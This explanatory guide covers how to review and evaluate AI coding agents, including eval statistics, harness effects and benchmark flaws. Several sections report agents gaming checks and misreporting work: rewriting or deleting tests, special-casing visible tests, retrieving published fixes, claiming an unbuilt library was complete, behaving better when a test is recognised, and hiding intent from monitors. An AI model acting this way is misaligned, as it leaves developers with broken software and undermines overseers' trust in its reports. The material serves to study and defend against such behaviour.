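The argument against is that people asked to read everything don't really do it. Suppose a team's agents produce 30 changes a day. If a careful reading takes 40 minutes, reading them all takes 20 hours a day, and the likely result is 30 skims. If checking the evidence for a change takes ten minutes, the team can do that for all 30 in five hours and spend another four reading the six riskiest changes properly. (The numbers are invented.)

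Jarmak's general principle is that checking AI output must take less effort than accepting it uncritically. He describes research in which people checked more carefully when checking was easier or the consequences of mistakes were clearer. A reviewer is more likely to question a claim such as "the server refuses a missing password" if the test and its output are one click away.

Developers' preferences are consistent with this. When Newman and colleagues asked them which practices had helped most, the two most popular answers were having authors review their own changes before submitting them and giving reviewers more context about the author's intent, neither of which requires the reviewer to read more code.

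Reviewing the evidence works only as well as the team's choice of which changes to read in full. Changes to code that handles passwords, payments or data deletion deserve a full reading however short they are, and so do changes to code with weak tests. A team can check its choices by reading a random sample of the changes it considered low-risk. If it reads 50 and finds no serious fault, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such changes contain one that a careful reader would notice. If it finds one, it can read that kind of change more often.

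## What happens when the agent works towards the check itself?

An agent that knows how someone will check its work may pass the check without doing everything the person asked. It can tamper with the check, exploit a gap in it, or pass it honestly while neglecting the rest of the request. Suppose a website and a phone app share faulty password validation code, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent can read a test that sends an empty password for ana's account through the website.

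| Failure | What the agent does | Why the test passes |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the check | Rewrites the test to expect a successful login | The test now accepts the bug |
| Exploiting a gap | Refuses empty passwords for ana only | The test tries no other account |
| Neglecting the rest of the request | Adds a sound check to the website's own code and leaves the shared one broken | The test never uses the phone app |

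Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task. Its clearest forms are tampering and exploiting a gap. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts editing a test as tampering even if the final code is right, but does not count reading one. Neglect is harder to classify because nothing is wrong with the test or with the way the agent passed it.

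### A table component and 222 tests

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, studied neglect in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The agent had to take a data table that Microsoft had written in React, a web framework, and rebuild it in Angular, another web framework. It had to deliver a library, meaning code that other applications can reuse, and the instructions ruled out "monolithic demos". The original table served as the specification, so the agent could look up any behaviour it was unsure about.

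Ma and colleagues used 222 browser tests to compare the new table with the original. The tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. When the tests were available, the agent usually built that page too, so it could put code such as the sorting code directly in the page instead of in the library.

Each of two models ran three times under each of three sets of instructions, for 18 runs in total. Agents with access to the tests saw only the tests' names and results.

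| Instructions | Claude's scores | GPT's scores | Runs with tested behaviour in the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | Not comparable |
| Tests offered as "a development aid, not as the goal" | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6, both GPT |
| Tests offered without that warning | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries. They wrote their own unit tests, which missed most of the interactive behaviour. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided its unit tests were enough. Its library lacked 33 of the 222 behaviours.

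With the tests available, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The other, a nine-minute GPT run that never used the tests, scored 161. In seven of the 11, the page rather than the library handled at least one of four features: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and keyboard navigation. Counting each feature once per run, the page handled 20 of 48 across all 12 runs. In 12 of those 20 cases, the library had its own version, which the page didn't use. In the other eight, the library had no working code for the feature.

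In one GPT run, the agent produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. Its final message still listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" as implemented. A developer who believed that message and the score would have discovered the problem when they tried to use the table in another application.

### Disabling the library to see what breaks

Ma and colleagues could not tell these runs from the good ones by score, so they audited the code. A script checked whether the page called the library for each of the four features. To confirm the result, they replaced the library's code for a feature with code that did nothing and reran that feature's tests.

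The researchers disabled column resizing in the libraries from two runs that had both scored 222. In the Claude run, 12 of the 29 resizing tests then failed, so the page had been using the library. In the GPT run, all 29 still passed because the page was running its own copy, and the library's version had never been tested. All 29 tests still passed for each of the 12 ignored versions, while the three that the script had marked as in use all passed fewer tests.

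The method resembles mutation testing, but here an unnoticed fault more likely meant that nothing used the faulty code than that a test was weak, because the same tests had caught the same kind of fault in another run.

Ma and colleagues overstate their result when they say the near-perfect scores came from a page with the library "left dead or absent". Four of Claude's six runs with the browser tests scored 222 with the library in full use, a better result than either model achieved without the tests. But those four runs lacked unit tests of their own and a file for publishing the library, both of which were present in all three of Claude's runs without the browser tests.

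The warning in the instructions may have helped, since Claude put tested behaviour in the page only when the warning was missing. But the instructions without the warning differed in other ways too, and there were only three runs per cell. The runs without tests are also hard to compare with the others, because the agents supplied no page for the tests. The researchers wrote one for each library, and these pages could hardly contain the agent's shortcuts. One of them initially supplied navigation that the library lacked, and removing it cut that run's score from 170 to 148.

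Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were fair and a correct library would have passed them all. Under the broader definition used here, the runs with missing library code do count as reward hacking. The agents could neither read nor edit the tests, but these usual protections made no difference to where the agents put the code.

It's also unclear whether the agents knew they were working towards the check. One GPT agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds deliberate. But it later reported that the library was complete, so it may have lost track of what it had left out.

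### When only a cheat can pass

Deliberate cheating is easier to recognise when no honest solution can pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) is a set of programming problems whose tests conflict with the stated task, so an agent that passes has almost certainly broken the rules.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code. The models disavowed such strategies when asked about them, so misunderstanding what users wanted doesn't explain the behaviour.

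In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used these problems to study teams in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each problem's visible tests included one wrong expected answer. The instructions forbade special-casing the test inputs and invited the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams it cheated 33% of the time in the first round, before any agent had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated when theirs left it out.

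When the team's shared record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A rejected cheat still shows the next agent a method that passes the visible tests, and rejecting cheats afterwards only partly prevented copying. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated.

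The timing of warnings mattered. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if it had already marked the cheat as accepted. Cheating also carried over to new problems in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The gap narrowed to 39% versus 32% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Starting a new conversation for each task therefore seems a simple precaution.

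These percentages come from a trap, so they don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary work. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Still, agents could realistically encounter a faulty visible test, and their response depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could have copied an accepted cheat.

### How often agents cheat

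Despite that clean record, Opus 5.5 does cheat on other benchmarks. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios, and *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Agents Cheat Far Less Than Competitors* (InternetUA, 2026, in Ukrainian) gives the model's rate as 4.1%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a rate of roughly 30% on another benchmark, which is still in development. The same model can thus score 0%, 4% or 30%, depending on how tempting the tasks are and what counts as cheating.

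Cheating rates are more informative when agents are compared on the same set of tasks. In Gray Swan's test, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%. Some of this cheating happens outside coding. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a file another team was using because it had to free up storage.

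A low cheating rate can also mean that the model recognised the test. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in one of peralice's environments, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% without it and 53% with it). The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, a team should expect more cheating in everyday use than in an obvious test.

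There is less evidence from everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests removed a failing one, then reported the conversion as complete. The 2% covers serious misreporting of any kind, but wouldn't include a shortcut that the agent admitted to.

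Training runs give a closer view of the methods. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the developers of the Qwen models had software review one model's attempts at programming tasks:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate when present |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
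| Looking up an existing fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The team calls these behaviours "hacking-susceptible", so the table includes some attempts that weren't successful cheats. Attempts with tampering passed less often than average, perhaps because the model resorted to it on problems it couldn't solve. Attempts that retrieved the solution had the highest pass rate. Retrieval is possible because evals often start from a real project rolled back to an earlier date, and the later fix may still be in the project's history or online. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) is only about this form of reward hacking.

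### Four defences and their costs

| Defence | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent can't edit | Rewritten or deleted tests | Code that special-cases the test inputs | Someone else has to correct a test that really is wrong |
| A second, hidden set of tests | Code that works only on the visible tests | Working code in the wrong place | Writing the tests and replacing them after use |
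| Inspection of changes to tests | Weakened or missing tests | Any cheat that leaves the tests alone | Reviewers' time, since honest changes often update tests too |
| A check that the requested component is in use | Duplicate code in a demonstration page | Faults that the tests don't cover | Work specific to each request |

Making tests read-only is usually the least disruptive way to reduce cheating. *ImpossibleBench* compared tests that agents could edit, tests they could only read and tests they couldn't see. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable problems. Read-only tests restored performance on those problems and stopped agents from changing the tests, though agents could still cheat in other ways. A team that locks its tests should also give the agent an approved way to report a bad one, because otherwise the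 agent can only fail that test or cheat.

Inspection can be partly automatic. A script that lists every changed test file and the number of tests before and after would have exposed the test that disappeared in Zhang's example. A person still has to decide whether each change is legitimate. For instance, if the developer asked for a new error message, any test that checks for the old one has to change.

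Reading the trace catches some cheats that don't show in the final code, such as copying a published fix. The Qwen team added trace monitoring to its training, along with a filter for badly specified tasks. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The figures don't separate the monitor's effect from the filter's. Training against a monitor is also risky, because in earlier experiments that Vaid cites, models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent.

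None of this would have exposed the unused libraries in *Building to the Test*, because even completely hidden tests would have passed if they ran on the agent's own page. The direct remedy is to run the tests on a page that someone else wrote to call the delivered library. The researchers had to do this for the runs without tests, and each page and its supporting code took between 1,240 and 3,392 lines because every agent had designed its library differently. If the request specified how other code should call the library, one page would probably work for every attempt. Disabling the component and rerunning the tests takes less work, but this is possible only if the component exists.

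### Feedback without a narrower target

The experiments with outside feedback showed that agents repair more of their mistakes when they learn which tests failed. But the agents also start aiming to pass those tests. In *Building to the Test*, seeing only the tests' names and results changed what the agents worked on. One Claude agent planned to find out "what the tests expect to understand the minimum implementation needed". The library it built was sound, but the agent was now aiming for something narrower than the request.

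Feedback also stops when the visible tests pass. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed hidden ones. In one setting, a model passed the visible tests on all 55 attempts and so revised nothing. Five of those programs failed hidden tests, and extra rounds of feedback would not have fixed them.

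*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tried an obvious response, showing the agent more tests. The benchmark has 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. One agent's database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it handled each feature in isolation.

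Adding visible tests for combinations shrank the gap between the two pass rates from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task. The gap grew by 25 points on a C compiler task and barely changed on several others. More tests seem to help when the agent could do the work but didn't know that it mattered, but they can't give the agent an ability it lacks.

Deliberate exploits were rare in the programs Zhao and colleagues inspected, so their term for the whole gap, "reward hacking", is too strong. Combining features is also harder than handling them one at a time, so an agent could easily show a gap without cheating. The most blatant exploit was a "compiler" that stored the expected results for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of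 the hidden ones, but the software managing the run kept whichever version did best on the visible tests.

A held-out check deals with this by using separate sets of tests to guide the agent and to judge the result. Suppose a team has 200 tests, shows the agent a random 140 and keeps back 60. The agent's finished software passes all 140 visible tests and 48 of the 60 hidden ones, or 80%. The 80% is the better estimate of how the software handles behaviour the agent wasn't tuning it for.

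*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) used this design in its second study. The failure reports in the first study had included the expected answers, but those in the second left them out. The agents in the second study also knew that a held-out set existed and that memorising the visible cases wouldn't help. The experimenters scored the held-out cases after each run ended.

Hidden tests are more useful for measuring results than for detecting cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a model judge detected clear cases of reward hacking very well and that hidden tests added little. But a judge looking for cheating would have had no reason to flag a database that was built honestly but failed on combined queries.

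A held-out set also becomes less useful as the agent sees more of it. If the team in the example shows the agent the 12 hidden tests it failed, the agent may fix all 12, but a score of 60 out of 60 is then much weaker evidence about behaviour the tests don't cover. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a system that deliberately moves failed hidden tests into the visible set in production, which leaves fewer hidden tests to judge the next version. The team can slow this loss by describing the faulty behaviour without showing the test. For example, it can tell the agent that "the phone app still accepts an empty password", then use a new test with a different account to check whether the agent fixed the whole problem.

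## How is an agent evaluated as a system, and how many runs are enough?

A team evaluates a coding agent by running the model and its harness together on tasks like the team's own work and counting how often the outcome is right. The number of runs needed depends on what the team wants to find out. Thirty successes in thirty independent trials rule out a failure rate above about 10%, but detecting a two-point difference between two agents can take nine runs of a 500-task benchmark per agent.

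### Building the suite

Anthropic's guide to evals recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. A team can find these tasks in its bug tracker, support queue and the checks it already does by hand before a release. A small set is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects.

A task is clear enough if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on any solution. "Let users save extra IP addresses" is not clear enough, because one expert might accept a form that saves malformed addresses and the other might reject it. The agent also needs access to every requirement the grader checks. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, required a script without specifying where to put it, but the tests checked only one location.

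Each task should come with a reference solution that passes every grader, which proves that the task is solvable. An equally easy check is to confirm that submitting no change fails. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran both checks on all 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of a public benchmark. When they revised a task's instructions, they also had an engineer who had not seen the reference solution do the task from the new text alone. If an agent fails a task in every one of 100 trials, Anthropic advises suspecting the task first.

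The suite also needs cases where the agent should not act. When Anthropic built an eval for web search, it included questions that need a search, such as today's weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. With only the first kind, an agent that searched for everything would have scored perfectly. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be a bug report about behaviour that is correct, where the right response is to explain this and leave the code unchanged.

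Every trial should start from a clean copy of the environment. Leftover files can help an agent, as when Claude read the project history from earlier trials. They can also hurt it, as when a full disk makes ten trials fail for the same reason. Grading in a second clean copy is safer still. Dan and colleagues found that when the tests ran in the agent's own environment, a script could get full marks without editing any source code by replacing Python with a program that printed "PASSED". They now apply the agent's changes to a fresh copy and run the tests there.

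Graders can be code, calibrated models or people. Anthropic suggests giving partial credit for tasks with several parts. Before relying on the score, someone should read a sample of the traces to check that the failures were fair.

### Capability and regression evals

A capability eval contains tasks that the agent still struggles with, so its pass rate should start low, while a regression eval contains tasks that the agent already handles, so its pass rate should stay close to 100%. As the agent improves, tasks move from the capability eval to the regression eval.

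A capability eval stops being useful when the agent passes nearly every task. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's short coding evals didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks.

Regression evals have a different problem, false alarms. Suppose an agent passes each of 40 regression tasks 99% of the time. A full run has a 33% chance of at least one failure, so a team that blocked a change after any failure would block about a third of its harmless changes. Mullen and Gunderman recommend running these evals in batches and tracking the overall pass rate instead of blocking changes based on a single run.

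### From 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% on it in about a week, with no change to the model. The benchmark team's account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, separates the causes:

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's standard harness, CORE-Agent | 42% |
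| Claude Code as the harness | 78% |
| Claude Code, with eight answers regraded as correct and one task removed | 95% |

About two-thirds of the rise therefore came from the harness. The grading faults were mostly small. The team had run each task three times by hand and used the spread of the results to set a range of acceptable answers. When all three results were identical, the range had no width, and a rounding difference counted as an error. In Anthropic's example, the reference answer was 96.124991… and the grader rejected 96.12. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the team removed one task, which depended on a dataset that was no longer online. Few of these faults were noticeable when the best agents scored about 20%, because those agents rarely got far enough to encounter them.

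Claude Code didn't help every model. Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62%, but Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42%. The team suggests that newer models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions limit stronger models, but it tested neither idea. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a single run for each of these results. Its scores move in steps of 2.2 points, which implies 45 tasks. Opus 4.1's fall is therefore only four tasks and could be due to chance, while Opus 4.5's gain of 16 tasks with Claude Code is very unlikely to be due to chance.

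Faults can also inflate scores. Opus 4.8 Max's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor, which makes a coding agent, sealed the project history and restricted internet access.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe what happens over several attempts at a task. If p is the chance that one trial succeeds, and the k trials are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that at least one succeeds

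pass^k = pᵏ, the chance that all of them succeed

For a task that an agent gets right 75% of the time, the two soon diverge:

| Trials | At least one success | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 42% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 6% |

The first measure is relevant when someone can recognise a good result, for example by running a reliable test on three candidate fixes. Without such a test, a developer has to guess which fix works. The second measure is relevant when the agent repeats the same job without supervision, such as updating a project's dependencies every week.

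For a whole suite, a team has to calculate these figures for each task and then average them. Suppose an agent always passes one task and passes another half the time. Its chance of three straight passes is 100% on the first task and 12.5% on the second, which averages 56%. Cubing its average pass rate of 75% would give only 42%.

Real suites can depart even further from the simple formula. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one harness, the model Devstral-2 succeeded in 63.5% of its trials. From that average, the formula predicts five straight successes on 10% of tasks, but the measured figure was 49.1%. Most tasks were either easy or nearly impossible for the agent, so its results on each task were fairly consistent across runs.

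They estimated the figures by counting combinations. If an agent succeeds in c of m trials, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

If an agent succeeds in seven of ten trials, there are 120 ways to choose three of those trials. All but one of these choices include at least one success, so the estimated chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is 99%. Only 35 contain three successes, so the estimated chance that all three runs succeed is 29%.

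### The margin around a score

A score on a sample of tasks is an estimate of how the agent would do on all tasks of that kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual 95% margin for pass-or-fail tasks as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of tasks. For 80% on 50 tasks:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11

The agent's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

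The formula is unreliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. After 30 successes in 30 trials, it gives a margin of error of zero, though the agent could still fail. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a perfect record. For 30 trials, that rate is about 9.5% (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 30 straight successes can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure.

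These calculations assume that every trial uses a different task. Suppose a team runs ten tasks five times each, and the agent always passes eight and always fails two. The score is 80% over 50 trials, but the repeats add no information about other tasks, so the margin of error is still about 25 points, the same as for running each of the ten tasks once.

Agents are rarely that consistent, so repeats usually help somewhat. In Miller's example, the agent's chance of success varies evenly from 0% on the hardest task to 100% on the easiest. Running every task twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of tasks instead takes the same number of runs as repeating each task once, and cuts the variance by half.

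Similar tasks cause the same problem in a milder form. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times as large as the one calculated by assuming every question was independent. Twenty tasks from one part of a codebase probably aren't independent either.

### Identical runs, different scores

Measuring how much an agent varies still requires repeated runs. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the best and worst of ten runs with the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness from its choice of words, did not make the runs identical. On one Django task at that setting, the reasoning in two runs was word-for-word the same until one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the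 first run, the agent then looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

They calculate that, with typical variation, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and the same chance of detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These figures are for a fixed set of 500 tasks and fairly old models, but newer models vary too. When Nukrai and colleagues ran their web-application benchmark three times, the standard deviation was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. Opus and Sonnet were only 0.001 apart in the main results, so those results don't show which is better.

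Ranking agents on a single task is even harder. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six agent-model combinations 52 times. With only three runs each, the weaker of two combinations came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling them apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

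Three runs were enough, however, to reliably get a better program than one run produced, provided that someone rejected any runs that broke the rules and then kept the best of the rest. Only 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules, but they included the seven with the highest scores.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Jarmak recommends a paired comparison, which runs both agents on the same tasks and subtracts one agent's score from the other's on each task. Some tasks are hard for every agent, and the subtraction cancels out much of this shared difficulty, which is otherwise a large source of noise.

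Suppose a team tries an old and a new prompt once each on the same 100 tasks. (The numbers are invented.)

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt passes | 68 | 2 |
| Old prompt fails | 12 | 18 |

The old prompt passes 70 of 100 tasks and the new one passes 80. Both prompts had the same result on 86 tasks. Of the 14 that changed, 12 favoured the new prompt. If neither prompt were better, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1.3% of the time (this calculation is called McNemar's test). With this paired comparison, the margin of error on the ten-point difference is 7 points. If the team instead treated the results as two unrelated samples, the margin would be about 12 points, so the prompts could be equally good. An unpaired comparison would need nearly three times as many tasks to match the paired margin.

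Pairing works only if both agents get the same task. Jarmak describes an experiment whose design had to change because one side received a modified copy of each codebase while the other received the original, so the tasks differed even though they had the same names. Time limits, permissions and graders must also match.

Jarmak also advises choosing in advance the smallest difference that would change the team's decision, then checking whether the eval could detect it. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, did this calculation for paired runs on SWE-bench Verified. With 45 hard tasks, a single run of each agent would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a 5-point difference four times in five. A null result from the smaller set would therefore be weak evidence that two agents are equally good.

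Even a statistically significant result can come from an unusual run. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in three harnesses on the 445 tasks, the scores were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, one harness scored 3.4 points lower than another, a significant difference. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

### Noise from machines

Some of the variation comes from the computers that run the eval. For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the company ran the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on memory and processing power. Three of them show the pattern:

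| Limit | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's specification, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | No clear change |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Relaxing the limit up to three times the specification only prevented crashes, mostly in trials that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the extra resources made some tasks easier. On a statistics task, some models started by installing a large set of standard tools and ran out of memory under the tight limit. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less memory. So the limit partly determines which approach the eval rewards.

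The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard leads under three points unless the setups match. Its staff also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly at busy times, but they did not measure this.

Infrastructure problems can also reduce the number of tasks an agent is tested on. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for two of its models because of such problems. The 23 missing tasks leave a model's score on the full set uncertain by up to 4.6 percentage points.

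### How much does the harness matter?

Published comparisons suggest that the harness greatly affects an agent's score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites scores of 52.1% and 57.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 in two harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites 45.9% and 55.4% for the same model on SWE-bench Pro.

Liu and Han point out that most such comparisons rest on single runs, so they also measured how much results change on a rerun. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hard tasks, switching harness changed the result of 13% of tasks at the median, and rerunning the same harness changed the same share. Switching model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best, though costs differed by a factor of up to three or four for one model.

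There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the others, apparently because it didn't let the model continue after a response hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found a larger effect when the amount of text the model could see at once was limited. Shortening old tool outputs as the text neared that limit, and intervening when the agent repeated itself or stalled, raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a much larger limit, the agent did about equally well on the same benchmark with or without these changes.

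These results are consistent with each other if a harness affects success mainly when it interferes with the model, by cutting off its responses or running out of space. Established harnesses seldom do this on ordinary repair tasks. A team can't know in advance whether its own harness will interfere, so it should run its evals in the harness its developers use.

### When to run the eval again

An eval result describes one combination of model, prompt, tools and codebase, and even a small change to any of them can make it out of date. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added an instruction to Claude Code in April 2026 that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, after several weeks of testing had shown no regression. When users complained about quality, Anthropic ran a broader set of evals, and one showed a 3% drop for two models.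 It removed the instruction four days after release and said it would run a broad set of evals on each model for every future change to the system prompt.

Rerunning a suite can miss a fault that its tasks never trigger. In the same period, a bug made Claude Code keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic's evals did not initially reproduce the problems users were reporting. An eval whose trials all start fresh and run without a break would never trigger this bug. The team would have to add a task that resumes a session after more than an hour idle.

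A team that switches to a new model needs to rerun the whole suite, including any comparison of harnesses, because Liu and Han found that which harness performs better depends on the model. After changing one tool, the team can start with the tasks that use it, then run the regression eval to look for side effects. For a new codebase, the team needs some new tasks from that codebase, since a high score on a Python web service is weak evidence that the agent can work well on a C compiler.

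Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the names of the models they used, but the companies hosting those models could still change the software behind them without notice. A team that uses a hosted model should therefore repeat its regression eval on a schedule. When it tests a new prompt, it should rerun the old one at the same time, because last month's score may reflect a different version of the model or a busier server.

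## Do published benchmark scores carry over to other work?

Published benchmark scores carry over to other work only roughly. An agent that is far ahead on a public coding benchmark will probably do well on a team's own tasks, but its success rate there may be very different. The scores also contain errors. In 2026, OpenAI found serious flaws in two of the most widely used coding benchmarks. Some of these flaws lower scores and others raise them.

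### How a past change becomes a graded task

SWE-bench grades agents on bugs that open-source projects have already fixed, using the projects' own tests. Developers write such tests to check one change, usually one they have just made. A test may call a function by the name its author chose, or check a detail that the maintainers settled in a long discussion. This does no harm inside the project, where the test only has to accept one solution, but a benchmark's tests need to accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one.

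In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the worst tasks from SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

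The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model often failed them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The other 362 tasks may contain flaws too, though a task that o3 solved every time is unlikely to have tests that reject correct work. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) checked 40 tasks that five leading agents had all failed, judged 14 invalid, and estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark, which is lower than the audit found.

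In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, as with the `get_annotation` function described earlier, which the task description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, developers of the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs in one pull request. The benchmark's description covers only one, but the tests check all three, so models often failed because they fixed only the bug they had been told about.

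OpenAI also found contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One Django task needs a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, and found that each could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the correct fix and details of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code that the developers had removed. This is weaker evidence, because the model could have learned those lines from the project as it was before the fix.

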